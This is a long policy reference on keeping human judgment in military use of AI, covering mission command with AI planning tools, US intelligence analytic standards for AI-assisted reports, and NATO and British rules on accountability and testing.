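Commanders can judge an AI tool's competence as they would a subordinate's, but only task by task. The Army expects commanders to keep assessing their subordinates and to delegate accordingly. A person who succeeds at a hard task can usually do the easier ones in the same field. Nichols cites test results from METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, to show that this assumption is unreliable for software. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts,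 yet failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Twenty sound supply plans from a tool are therefore weak evidence that it will get a bridge's weight limit right. Nichols wants officials to test agents against specific missions and to repeat the tests after any retraining. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, doubts that past performance is enough to judge probabilistic systems, and proposes assessing how well a system fits the environment in which a staff uses it.

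Both assessments reject mutual trust between a commander and an AI tool. The Army values such trust partly because people show more initiative when they expect their commander to back them. Software does not need that encouragement, so losing this benefit matters little. The bigger problem is that a tool has nothing to lose. A commander can retrain, relieve or punish an officer who misuses authority, but an agent "has no career to end", as Nichols puts it, so the commander bears the whole burden. Agents can also fail together, because many may run on copies of one model. Major Andy Bell adds in *Could Autonomous Systems Hold Rank?*, an essay for the British site Wavell Room, that soldiers trust a leader partly because the leader is under the same fire.

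The case for shared understanding is weaker than the revised rating suggests. Hepworth and colleagues argue that a machine can hold a working model of the mission, its constraints and the commander's intent. But they acknowledge that researchers have measured only how well people understand machines, and have not defined what it means for a machine to understand people. A commander therefore has no test of whether the tool's model of the mission is correct.

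*How do you Command an Army of Intelligent Things?* (2017) predicted that people, who leave many of their assumptions unspoken, would find it "difficult and infuriating" to state their intent as formally as machines required. Language models have removed much of that work because, as *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) points out, they can interpret goals in ordinary language on the fly. But having to state intent formally forced people to notice what they had left out. A language model can fill the gap with a plausible guess, and the commander may never learn that anything was missing.

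Some staffs use AI to find out what the commander wants. In *My Commander Is Available 24/7*, Eads describes D6.1, an AI persona of the commander of the US Army's 2d Cavalry Regiment that staff officers can consult at any hour. It could help an officer prepare for a briefing. But D6.1's answers are predictions of the commander's views, and an officer who took one as guidance could plan around an intent that the commander never gave. The Army tells commanders to deliver their intent in person when possible, so that subordinates can clear up specific points on the spot.

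Disciplined initiative depends on noticing that the plan no longer serves its purpose. A tool can check for listed conditions, such as a blocked road, but the change that matters may not be on the list. INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from the US National Defense University, concludes that autonomous AI systems "cannot yet accurately interpret intent" and that people must be able to intervene at every level. The Army's rule to act when in doubt relies on years of shared schooling and training. It is safer for a planning tool in a headquarters to ask when in doubt, because the people who can answer are in the same room and asking takes seconds.

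Both assessments rate risk acceptance as suitable for machines because machines are good at quantifying risk, but that reason supports only part of the rating. In the story, the vehicle estimates the time, exposure and chance of breakdown for each route, and the commander chooses. A tool can estimate a risk, but only the commander can accept it, which means deciding that the objective is worth the risk and answering for the result.

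### Two sentences and one road

Suppose the imagined brigade must now hold the enemy back while the rest of its division withdraws across a river over a single bridge. The commander's intent is: "Hold the enemy south of the ridge until 18:00 to give the division time to cross. At the end, the bridge is intact and in our hands." A lieutenant and a planning tool each draft a plan to protect the bridge.

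The tool's plan puts mines and barriers across the only road to the bridge to give the enemy the least chance of reaching it. At 18:00 the enemy is south of the ridge, the division has had the time it needed, and the brigade holds an intact bridge. The plan has satisfied both sentences, but the division's vehicles are stuck behind the barriers. The lieutenant's plan leaves a lane open, with a platoon ready to close it in ten minutes. It also satisfies both sentences but protects the bridge slightly less well, a risk the lieutenant accepts because the bridge matters only if the division can use it.

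A current language model would probably take the road into account in a case this simple. Software that reduces intent to a list would be more likely to miss it. For example, *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language* (2022) represents commander's intent as a set of goals and constraints, which would include the need for an open road only if someone stated it. A language model could still miss something less obvious. For example, the lieutenant may know that the division's last battalion always runs late, which the commander left out because everyone in the room knew it.

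For the tool, somebody has to write these things down. The additions might look like this.

| Addition | Wording for the bridge | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Keep one lane open to the division's heaviest vehicles until its last unit has crossed. Use the engineers' latest report on the bridge. | A plan that protects the bridge by closing it, or that relies on old data |
| Stop conditions | If no plan keeps the lane open, produce none and state which requirements conflict. Stop if the engineers' report is more than six hours old. | A plan that quietly drops a requirement |
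| Matters to refer upward | Ask the commander if the division will not finish crossing by 18:00, or if a plan would risk destroying the bridge. | A plan that releases the brigade on time and strands a battalion |

The limit on sources matters even when a tool only gives advice. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) argues that an agent's freedom to seek information "confers decision rights", because its choice of sources determines what information the commander can use. If the tool never consults the engineers' report, the commander may approve a plan to send tanks over a bridge without learning that it cannot carry them.

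### Is this still mission command?

These additions turn the intent into a specification, and a critic could fairly reply that this is close to detailed command, the opposite approach, in which the commander prescribes how to do the job. Some proposals support this criticism. In a Modern War Institute article, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett proposes giving drones a form of commander's intent to follow when jamming cuts them off from their operators. In his example, the drone searches listed areas in order for listed targets, then flies back towards its operator until it can transmit what it found. Corbett himself calls these key tasks "discrete instructions". *Synthesized Command & Control* goes further and would build the commander's intent and constraints into the AI system.

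*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* argues that mission command should centralise only the intent. If a commander delegates only execution, the concept is "rather empty", since even Russian forces decentralise execution. On that view, a drone working through a list is not under mission command.

The criticism is right about the drone but only partly right about the bridge. A requirement to keep a lane open still leaves the tool a choice of plans, which an order fixing the position of every mine would not. The U.S. Army also treats control as a matter of degree. Commanders tighten it for air assaults and river crossings, which need close timing, and loosen it for a pursuit. They weigh factors such as subordinates' training, trust, shared understanding, and the legal or ethical ambiguity of the situation. A tool that cannot return trust, and whose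 understanding nobody can measure, calls for tighter control than a trained lieutenant does. An officer can therefore give it more explicit orders without departing from existing doctrine.

Those orders take time to write, which matters to a commander who uses the tool for its speed. But most of the limits recur from one mission to the next, so a brigade could put the rules on sources and old data in its standing procedures. The Army already tells commanders not to repeat in an order what those procedures cover. That would leave two or three lines to write on the day. The lieutenant who heard the commander's briefing is the right person to write them, because choosing them requires understanding the purpose. Calculations such as march times and fuel need little written instruction, since a planner can say beforehand what a correct answer looks like. A person should make the choices that depend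 on the purpose, such as whether the road matters more than the bridge's safety, even if that is slower.

The staff also needs a way to check whether the tool's plan follows the purpose of the order or only its words. Commanders check this with human subordinates by asking for a plan in return. In 1864 Ulysses S. Grant told his fellow Union general William T. Sherman to break up Joseph E. Johnston's Confederate army and left the method to him. Sherman replied that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union force, which showed that he understood his part in the larger campaign. A language model can restate an order fluently, so a good restatement is weaker evidence that it has understood the purpose.

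A better check would be to change the situation. For example, the staff could tell both the lieutenant and the tool that the division will now cross by another bridge. The lieutenant should ask whether the brigade still needs to hold this one. If the tool's new plan defends it as before, with no question to the commander, the tool has followed only the words. The check takes a few minutes, and an observer can see the result.

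Speed could still weaken mission command between human commanders and their subordinates. Air University's *Mission Command* includes a warning that senior commanders who see the same information as their subordinates may sacrifice mission command on the "altar of speed and efficiency" and bypass subordinates' initiative. Lieutenants would then get less practice at interpreting intent, a skill they need to write a tool's limits.

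## What do intelligence standards ask of analysts who use AI?

US intelligence analysts must show their sources, doubts and reasoning in their reports, and reviewers regularly score such reports on a common scale. Few other rules on judgment are routinely assessed this way. But the reviewers score the finished text, which a language model can now draft, and can only infer the thinking behind it.

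### Nine standards and seven probability bands

Congress ordered common standards in 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons, according to Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues in *Better Together* (2019). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the other US intelligence organisations, issued them as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The current text is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), with later amendments. It calls for analysis that is objective, politically independent, timely and informed by all available sources, and that meets nine "tradecraft" standards:

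1. Describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods.
2. Express and explain uncertainty.
3. Separate intelligence information from the analyst's assumptions and judgments.
4. Assess plausible alternative explanations.
5. Address what matters to the reader, including the implications.
6. Argue clearly and logically.
7. Explain whether a judgment has changed since earlier reports.
8. Make accurate judgments, without avoiding difficult ones.
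9. Use visual information where it helps.

The standard on uncertainty is the most exact, because it ties words to probabilities.

| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
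| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

If analysts use the scale well, between 55 and 80 of every 100 events they call "likely" will happen. Confidence describes how good the evidence and logic are, not how probable the event is. An analyst can have high confidence that a coin has an even chance of landing heads. To avoid confusion, the directive forbids stating a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

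The Pentagon's texts do not give "appropriate levels of human judgment" a comparable meaning. But ODNI's directive also leaves room for interpretation, because analysts apply the standards "in a manner appropriate to" a report's purpose, sources, deadline and customers. A crisis note written in two hours may therefore say less about alternatives than an estimate that takes months, though the directive does not specify how much less.

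### How reviewers score a report

The directive requires the head of each intelligence organisation to run a review programme based on the standards, train analysts in them every year and report annually to ODNI. ODNI also runs its own reviews across the intelligence community and reports the findings to Congress. The results feed into training, but the directive sets no minimum score and no penalty for a poor report.

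Reviewers use an unpublished 26-page rating scale, which van Gelder (2019), of a University of Melbourne research group on reasoning, describes. Two raters agree on an assessment and a third checks it. Reviewers rate a report as poor, fair, good or excellent on eight of the nine standards and add written comments. The ninth, accuracy, has the levels "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned", which seem to grade how plainly a report states its judgments. Raters usually cannot know yet whether a forecast will come true.

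The scale has no rule for combining the ratings. If a manager adds them up, a report with terrible logic can make up for it with good charts and clear sourcing. Van Gelder prefers a minimum level for reasoning, whatever the other scores. A trainer who wanted a pass mark for AI-assisted reports would need a similar minimum, since a neat layout should not compensate for an invented source.

### One rater or several

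Marcoci and colleagues tested whether different people applying the scale reach the same result. They recruited 15 raters with postgraduate training in the arts or humanities and experience of marking essays. After two hours of training, each rater independently scored 64 reports over four days. The reports dealt with four invented intelligence problems. The researchers left out the standard on changes from earlier reports because it did not apply.

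The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which runs from 0 to 1. It is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the reports rather than from chance or differences between the raters.

| Raters whose scores are averaged | Agreement | Usual description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | Poor |
| 2 | 0.50 | Fair |
| 3 | 0.61 | Good |
| 6 | 0.77 | Excellent |
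| 15 | 0.90 | Excellent |

Averaging helps because one rater's harshness partly cancels another's leniency. If a single rater's agreement is *r*, a standard formula predicts *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) for the average of *k* raters. With *r* = 0.366, that gives 0.63 for three raters and 0.90 for 15, close to the measured values. The result for three raters is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.80.

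Clearer criteria can improve agreement among raters almost as much as adding raters. When the researchers dropped the standard on visual information, agreement among three raters rose from 0.61 to 0.76, almost as much as if they had doubled the number of raters. Removing the items that reviewers interpret differently could therefore greatly improve a checklist for AI drafts.

Professional reviewers may be more consistent than the novices in the 2019 study, but real intelligence reports are also harder to judge than its self-contained exercises. ODNI's reviewers discuss their ratings, while the study averaged independent scores. Still, its results suggest that a single reviewer's score deserves little weight, and the services' memoranda on generative AI rely on a single user's check. That check is often easier, because two officers are more likely to agree on a travel time than on the quality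 of an argument.

Raters can also agree and still be wrong. Participants complained of "box-ticking", and one felt that the scale "rewarded just putting headings and separating information". A tired rater can find the words "we assume" without asking whether the assumption matters. However, van Gelder reports a separate study in which scores on the scale broadly matched his team's own expert assessments.

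In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue that tradecraft norms grew out of the common sense of influential insiders, with little systematic testing, and that some accepted practices could make analysis worse. If they are right, a model trained to comply with the standards would reproduce the standards' faults. Even so, analysis that follows the standards gives a reader more to inspect than a conclusion alone.

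### From ethics principles to a directive on AI

ODNI published principles of AI ethics and a longer ethics framework in 2020. Dean Souleles, then its chief technology adviser, said in FedScoop that the agencies were adopting AI because they "simply cannot hire enough analysts" for the volume of data. One principle commits the agencies to temper the technology's suggestions with human judgment, especially where an action could deprive people of constitutional rights. The framework turns the principles into questions for people who buy, build and use AI, such as at what points a person must take part in a decision. Each agency decides its own answers, and neither document has a rating scale like the one for reports.

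In December 2024 ODNI standardised how agencies cite open-source and commercial information, including AI-powered services, according to Federal News Network. MeriTalk reports that the rules also cover generative AI tools. They extend the standard on sourcing, because readers who don't know that a chatbot supplied a passage cannot judge how far to believe it.

Belfer Center (2024), a report from a Harvard research centre, urged ODNI to update Directive 203 to clarify who owns the analysis when AI helps to produce it. ODNI instead answered the question in a separate text, Intelligence Community Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under that directive, intelligence staff remain "responsible and accountable for the analysis, decisions, and outcomes" that they derive with AI.

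Directive 505 also has several provisions that affect an analyst directly:

- Staff must understand the appropriate use of each AI tool they work with.
- They must be able to review, challenge, and reject or replace the tool's findings "when appropriate".
- Recipients must learn, for instance through a watermark, when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive, unless security considerations prevent it.
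- Where relevant, AI must let staff comply with the analytic standards and the sourcing rules.

Under the last provision, a tester could reject a tool that summarises 200 reports without showing which one supports each sentence, because the analyst would find it hard to describe the sources. The requirement that analysts be able to reject a finding is a weaker safeguard, because a tool can meet it even if the analyst accepts every finding. Much as Directive 3000.09 requires weapons that allow judgment, this clause requires an opportunity to disagree but sets no measure of whether analysts use it well.

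An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that Directive 505 only partly updates the standards. It recommends that analysts record the data that went into an AI tool, the prompts they used and their reasons for choosing a model. A reviewer could then see, for example, whether the analyst asked the model for evidence against a conclusion or only for evidence supporting it. The directive already requires AI systems that agencies can audit, but it does not make the prompts part of a report's sourcing.

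### After the rescission of NSM-25

In June 2026, NSPM-11 rescinded National Security Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance" but did not list that guidance. Some of the intelligence documents depend on the old memorandum much more than others.

| Document or provision | Link to NSM-25 | Likely position after June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 203, analytic standards | None; it is older | Unaffected |
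| 2020 ethics principles and framework | None; they are older | Unaffected until ODNI replaces them |
| NSM-25's companion framework on AI governance | Issued with it | Rescinded |
| Directive 505, analysts' accountability and right to reject AI findings | No direct reliance | Still applies, subject to revision |
| Directive 505, impact assessments and risk management | Explicitly relies on NSM-25 and its framework | Refers to rescinded rules |

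The better reading is that Directive 505 survives, although an official could read "associated guidance" to include all of it, since one clause states that it advances NSM-25's goals. The directive cites statutes and an older executive order as its authority, and NSPM-11 tells agencies to update their policies, which would be unnecessary if those policies had already lapsed. A federal statute, which PolicyRisk reproduces, also requires the director of national intelligence to set AI policies. ODNI still listed Directive 505 in July 2026. That month the community's *AI Ethics* page still offered the 2020 documents, but it also offered the companion framework, so the page is poor evidence of what is in force.

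The lost provisions mattered most for how agencies manage risk. Directive 505 had required agencies to apply NSM-25's minimum safeguards and restrictions on AI uses, and to report any waiver within three days. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects that NSPM-11 gives agencies little specific help in protecting rights. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Horowitz sees more continuity than change, chiefly because both memoranda hold people accountable. Even less has changed for an analyst who drafts with a chatbot, because the analytic standards never depended on either memorandum.

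Enforcement is a bigger worry than the standards' wording. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026), by a former CIA analyst, argues that Directive 203 binds analysts but not the leaders who can suppress their work. The CIA retracted 19 finished reports after its director concluded that they had failed to meet standards of objectivity. Curlee says the director offered no evidence for this. The ombudsman who hears complaints about bias works within ODNI itself. Curlee wants Congress to write the standards into law and require a written reason for any retraction.

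Staff cuts could also weaken review. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a hollowing out of the National Intelligence Council, the ODNI body that writes assessments for the whole intelligence community, with about 20 people removed or leaving by choice. These departures don't show that the reviewers who score reports have left too. But the agencies are also adopting AI quickly. CIA Director John Ratcliffe argued that "we have to be aggressive" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*). If there are more AI drafts and fewer experienced people to read them, checks by a single person would become more common.

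### Scoring a paragraph that a model drafted

Suppose an analyst asks a language model whether an enemy will repair a bridge, and the model writes this paragraph. The place and the reports are invented.

> The enemy's engineers will likely reopen the rail bridge at Dorva within ten days. Satellite images from 3 May show two crane barges beside the damaged span, and a source with direct access reported on 5 May that new girders had arrived. This judgment assumes that the river stays below flood level. Alternatively, the barges may be clearing wreckage so that boats can pass. That explanation would be more likely if the images due on 12 May showed no girders. The judgment is unchanged from the report of 28 April.

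The paragraph looks like good tradecraft. A reviewer who has the underlying reports can check part of it, but the rest depends on reasoning that the analyst may not have done.

| Standard | What the reviewer can check | What depends on the analyst's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Both reports exist and contain these facts | How much belief the human source deserves |
| Uncertainty | "Likely" is on the scale and means 55–80% | Why the chance is not 50% or 90% |
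| Evidence and judgment | The text marks an assumption about the river | Whether the judgment has hidden assumptions, such as that the girders are for this bridge |
| Alternatives | The text offers one, with a sign to watch for | Whether a more serious one is missing, such as that the barges are decoys |
| Change | The April report reached the same judgment | Whether anyone reconsidered it, or the model copied it |
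| Accuracy | The forecast is clear enough to check after ten days | Whether the reasons were sound, since the bridge could reopen by luck |

The text also does not explain why the evidence supports "likely" and nothing stronger, although the standard on uncertainty requires that explanation. A reviewer can see this from the text alone. A model could add a fluent explanation on request, but the analyst would still have to judge whether it was the real reason for the estimate or a plausible sentence written afterwards.

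The Air University research topic *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, proposed by the intelligence staff of the Air Force's 55th Wing, asks how to verify that a model meets Directive 203. Checking that statements trace to their sources is the easiest part. Software could match each cited report with the database and flag probability words that are not on the scale and sentences that mix likelihood with confidence. A reviewer who reads only the finished paragraph could rate its sourcing highly even if the girder report did not exist.

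Models have not always done well even on these visible features. John Borek and Seth Marcotte scored Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot on ODNI's rating scale and compared them with human analysts, according to the University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026). The models struggled to describe the quality of sources, express uncertainty, and separate facts from assumptions and judgments. They scored highest on analysis of alternatives, relevance and argument. Some of those high scores may reflect form more than substance, since the raters in Melbourne complained that the scale gave credit for including a feature, whatever its quality. As models get better at describing sources and using probability words, reviewers will lose some of the visible mistakes that now prompt them to look more closely.

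Checking the reasoning takes more work. Van Gelder points out that a rater who assesses alternatives properly has to think through the problem almost as fully as the writer did. He suggests that searching for specific faults may be more efficient than awarding points for every good feature. For the Dorva paragraph, a reviewer could look for a missing explanation that would change the judgment, such as decoys, and ask the analyst why the draft leaves it out.

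An office could also have analysts write down a probability before they open the model's draft. Suppose the analyst writes 50%, the draft reads "likely", and the final report keeps that word. The outcome at Dorva would not show which estimate was better, because a forecast of "likely" leaves a 20–45% chance that the bridge stays closed. After several hundred forecasts, the office could compare the analysts' first figures and the published ones with what happened. It would then know whether deferring to the model improved the forecasts, and on which subjects analysts should have trusted their own estimates.

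## What do NATO and its members say about the human role?

NATO's principles for military AI borrow the Pentagon's language on human judgment but assign no duties to any particular person. The United Kingdom's rulebook makes named senior officers accountable for AI and requires their organisations to produce evidence every year. These differences matter in practice now that all 32 members have access to the same AI platform, NATO's version of Maven.

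### Six principles

NATO adopted six Principles of Responsible Use in its first AI strategy in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They apply to all types of AI application, so they cover the imagined brigade's planning tool, which Directive 3000.09 does not. The principles are a baseline for members and do not override national commitments.

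Under NATO's responsibility principle, members develop and use AI "with appropriate levels of judgment and care", and "clear human responsibility shall apply in order to ensure accountability". The first phrase is almost identical to one in the Pentagon's 2020 principles. But the Pentagon requires its personnel to exercise the judgment, while NATO's sentence is about AI applications. NATO's wording doesn't specify whether the judgment has to come from the engineer, the captain who reads the output or the commander who approves the plan.

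The governability principle requires people to keep control of a system in use. Applications must allow "appropriate human-machine interaction", let people detect and avoid unintended consequences, and give them "the ability to take steps, such as disengagement or deactivation of systems". This suits a drone that flies in the wrong direction, because an operator can see the fault and switch the drone off. It is harder to apply to a planning tool that invents a phase line, because the error may go unnoticed.

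The reliability principle is more useful to testers. It calls for "explicit, well-defined use cases" and for testing within them throughout an application's life. A tester could reject a tool because a staff was using it for an untested task. The bias principle mainly concerns unfair treatment of people by gender, ethnicity or other traits, and does not mention automation bias.

### Certification and the 2024 revision

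NATO created a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to turn the principles into something project teams could use. Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) reports that the board began work in February 2023 on a certification standard for AI projects, due by the end of that year. The British rulebook of November 2024 still describes the standard as under development, so NATO seems to have missed the deadline.

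NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024, mainly because of generative AI. It first released only a summary with few details, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024). The published text keeps the six principles and adds practical aims, including assessment templates, an AI-ready workforce, and a network of test centres. NATO, which made accountability a principle in 2021, also lists accountability in human-machine teaming among the issues that need its attention.

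The strategy calls for test centres to examine AI under "a variety of technological, procedural and operational conditions". The word "procedural" would allow testers to include the staff. A centre could have the same officers use a planning tool with 45 minutes and then with 15, and count the errors that remain each time. But the strategy does not call for that test or set a result that a tool must reach. Certification also applies to a product, not to the staff who use it.

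### What NATO asks of Maven's users

NATO's communications agency, NCIA, announced in *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) that the alliance had bought its version of Maven from Palantir on 25 March 2025. The Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) reports that the system reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026 and is accredited for NATO's classified network. It can run models from different suppliers, such as France's Mistral and America's Meta. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* reported at the end of November that everyone in Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations, could use the system.

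NATO has published little about what these users must do. In August 2025, more than 100 people took a Maven course in Norway, with one version for general users and one for developers. The Joint Warfare Centre (2025) describes the course without mentioning a test or a standard that participants had to meet. A limited search found no public NATO rule on what users must check before they act on Maven's output, though the alliance may keep such rules on its classified network.

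Users also build their own applications inside Maven. They had made almost 50 by mid-2026, and Colonel Arnel David, the US officer who runs the project for NATO, expected "hundreds of builders" by the end of the year, according to SIGNAL Media's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026). Under the reliability principle, each application needs a defined use and a test. If a logistics officer builds one to rank supply routes for the section, the same person may build, test and use it, in which case nobody else has checked it for mistakes.

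NATO officers differ in emphasis. David told Forces News that mid-level officers who prefer to "stick with the PowerPoint" endanger the alliance's chances in a future war. Vice Admiral Morley was more cautious. Janes reported that he said of AI that NATO was "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us" and that it should enhance decisions under clear constraints. An article from the Command and Control Centre of Excellence (C2COE, 2025) still treated as an open question "at what positions" a human in the loop is necessary.

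### The British rulebook

British policy uses campaigners' preferred term, "meaningful human control", and treats "context-appropriate human involvement" as the way to achieve that control. This involvement may come during design, in testing, before a mission or at the moment of decision, depending on the system and its use. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) set out five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The responsibility principle requires "clearly defined means by which human control is exercised" throughout a system's life.

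The UK Ministry of Defence's term "context-appropriate" is as open as the American "appropriate", but the ministry also makes projects put its meaning in writing. Under *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, a project must state where people are involved and who is ultimately accountable for each agreed context of use, and must revisit this if the context changes. For the imagined brigade, the statement might say that the operations officer writes the question, the engineer checks the routes and the commander chooses the plan. A trainer could teach from that, although it would not specify how many bad routes the engineer is allowed to miss.

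JSP 936 explicitly covers software that develops courses of action. It exempts common office tools, such as Microsoft's Copilot, where the risk from the resulting material is low, but users must still check the output. The exemption would be hard to apply to an office chatbot that a staff used to draft a plan of attack, since the risk would no longer be low.

The ministry refuses to list acceptable and unacceptable systems. It argues that compliance depends on how a system does something, so almost any concept could be delivered well or badly. Because outsiders have no list of forbidden uses to cite, the written evidence for each project matters more.

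In JSP 936, "must" means a requirement is compulsory and "should" means a practice is recommended. The table shows which of the duties most relevant to human judgment are compulsory and which are recommended.

| Duty | Who carries it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Give the ministry's second most senior civil servant a yearly statement on AI ethics, backed by auditable evidence | The executive board of each major organisation, such as the Army | Must |
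| Ensure that assurance is in place for every AI project | The organisation's Responsible AI Senior Officer | Must |
| Tell that officer about medium-risk and high-risk projects | The project's senior responsible owner | Must |
| State where people are involved and who is accountable | Nobody named | Must |
| Write requirements for human performance and usability, with acceptance criteria | Nobody named | Must |
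| Train and supervise staff until they are competent | Nobody named | Must |
| Identify other sources of information when AI advises an operator | Nobody named | Should |
| Check AI output that supports important or risky decisions | "A relevant subject matter expert" | Should |

The text turns the principle of responsibility into a duty for a named person at the top of an organisation. It lets each organisation name the people responsible closer to the user, on the ground that organisations and projects vary too much for a single scheme. It recommends, but does not require, the check that would catch a false travel time.

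JSP 936 calls it "essential" that training include unusual cases that strain the human-machine team and force it back to manual methods. The force of this clause is unclear because it uses "essential" rather than "must" or "should". A related clause recommends that training planners consider users' need to "calibrate their trust" under different conditions. Staff must receive training until they are competent, but the ministry admits it has set no competency profiles for any AI role, so the level that instructors must bring them to is undefined.

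### At least as good as a person

JSP 936 offers one way to define that level. Where AI replaces an existing method, a project may be able to show that the AI is "Globally At Least Equivalent", meaning that it does no worse overall than that method. The ministry's example is route planning, where the risk of failure should be no greater than when people planned the routes.

This gives testers a number to work from if somebody has measured how well people did the job before. The standard is also low if those people did the job badly. A tool that only matched the people in the US Air Force's DASH-3 trial would pass, although about half its plans would fail.

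The comparison also has to count the errors that remain in the finished orders. Suppose officers who plan by hand make six errors in 100 travel times and catch four of them before the order goes out. A tool that makes five errors in 100 looks slightly better. But if the same officers read its polished draft less critically and catch only one, four errors reach the battalions instead of two. A project that compared only the drafts would therefore approve a tool that doubled the errors in the finished orders.

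JSP 936 has firmer rules for what follows a failure. An operational system that behaves outside acceptable bounds must be withdrawn from use until someone at the right level has reviewed it. AI rated a moderate risk needs approval within the organisation, AI rated major needs it from a defence-wide committee, and AI rated severe or critical needs it from the ministry's second permanent under secretary or, exceptionally, from ministers. These rules apply to the system, and JSP 936 sets no comparable consequence for staff who accept most of the occasional mistakes a sound tool makes.

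### Carrying it out

The UK Ministry of Defence presents JSP 936 as "the aiming point or ideal end state", and tells organisations that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan how they will comply. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), which covers the first year, reports that seventeen organisations had named a Responsible AI Senior Officer, including the three services and the company that makes Britain's nuclear warheads. These officers do not test, certify or deploy systems, and the ministry calls their role "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical".

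More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. Every officer reported that the biggest challenge was a shortage of suitably qualified people, which directly affects the recommended expert check. Because the ministry is reporting on itself, its general praise for the scheme is weaker evidence than the gaps it admits. The report also endorses having a responsible AI officer in each military unit, modelled on a safety officer, to spread guidance and report AI incidents. This would bring the duties closer to a brigade staff.

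Teams that build AI have more detailed guidance, including a handbook that the Defence AI Centre published in 2026, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Outsiders can read about the duty to assess risk, but the ministry's toolkit for assessing ethical risk, Part 2 of *JSP 936*, is not available to the general public.

### One platform, different national rules

As worded, JSP 936 also applies to foreign tools. When British forces use AI that others developed, the responsible officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy, and the check includes a statement of ethical assurance. A British officer in a NATO headquarters might therefore use Maven under a national check that does not apply to a colleague from another country.

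Other members disagree about whether to depend on Maven. France tested its own AI command system, Arcadia, in a NATO exercise in 2026, and General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the French Army staff, asked whether France should "adopt Maven blindly", according to SIGNAL Media. The Dutch lower house has called for an alternative to Palantir's products within two years. In *Europeanising NATO* (2026), the Estonian research centre ICDS describes uneven adoption across European members and says Europe should be able to use advanced models without the United States. The choice of supplier also affects users, because a country with its own system can decide what a targeting officer sees on screen and which checks come before approval. That country must then produce its own evidence that the checks work.

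*The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* (Burak Oktenli, 2026) considers a harder case, in which two allies with different national thresholds for permitting lethal action share a system that proposes it faster than a person can properly review. Oktenli argues that NATO has made its machines work together but has not settled whose threshold governs, or who is accountable, when the thresholds conflict. Oktenli proposes that each state declare its threshold in machine-readable form before the allies field the system. That would work for a rule such as "a colonel must approve" but not for "appropriate judgment", which has no machine-readable form.

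Australia, a close partner outside NATO, has the same gap in its doctrine. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, compares American, British and NATO texts. It finds that Australian doctrine on targeting and the law of war does not yet specify what standard applies to a soldier who has seconds to act on advice from a coalition partner's AI.

### The Political Declaration

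Wider agreement covers only general aims. The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in The Hague in February 2023. It places the use of military AI "within a responsible human chain of command and control" and applies to decision support as well as weapons. It calls on states to train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand a system's abilities and limits, so that they can make context-informed judgments and reduce the risk of automation bias. This is closer to the captain's problem than anything in NATO's principles, because it identifies automation bias as a risk to train against.

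By November 2023, 47 states had endorsed the declaration (Vergun, *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*). They included Britain, France, Germany, Canada and Japan, but not China, which the South China Morning Post called "notably absent". *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), published by CNAS, a Washington research centre, notes that the declaration is neither a binding treaty nor a detailed framework for regulation.

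Searches found no later count of endorsers and no reports by them on how they carry out the declaration. States may be training their forces without publishing anything. *Laying the Groundwork* comes closest to such a report, but it covers British policy and does not mention the declaration. American leadership has also weakened. Waldersee reports in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* that the United States and China both stayed out of another declaration on military AI in February 2026, which about a third of the countries at a summit in Spain accepted.

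The four questions from the start of this reference separate these texts more clearly than their principles do.

| Text | Observable act | Conditions | Pass mark | Who checks, and what follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO principles, 2021 | Switching a system off | A defined use case | None | NATO or national certification; no stated consequence |
| NATO revised strategy, 2024 | None for users | Varied conditions in tests | None | Test centres; no stated consequence |
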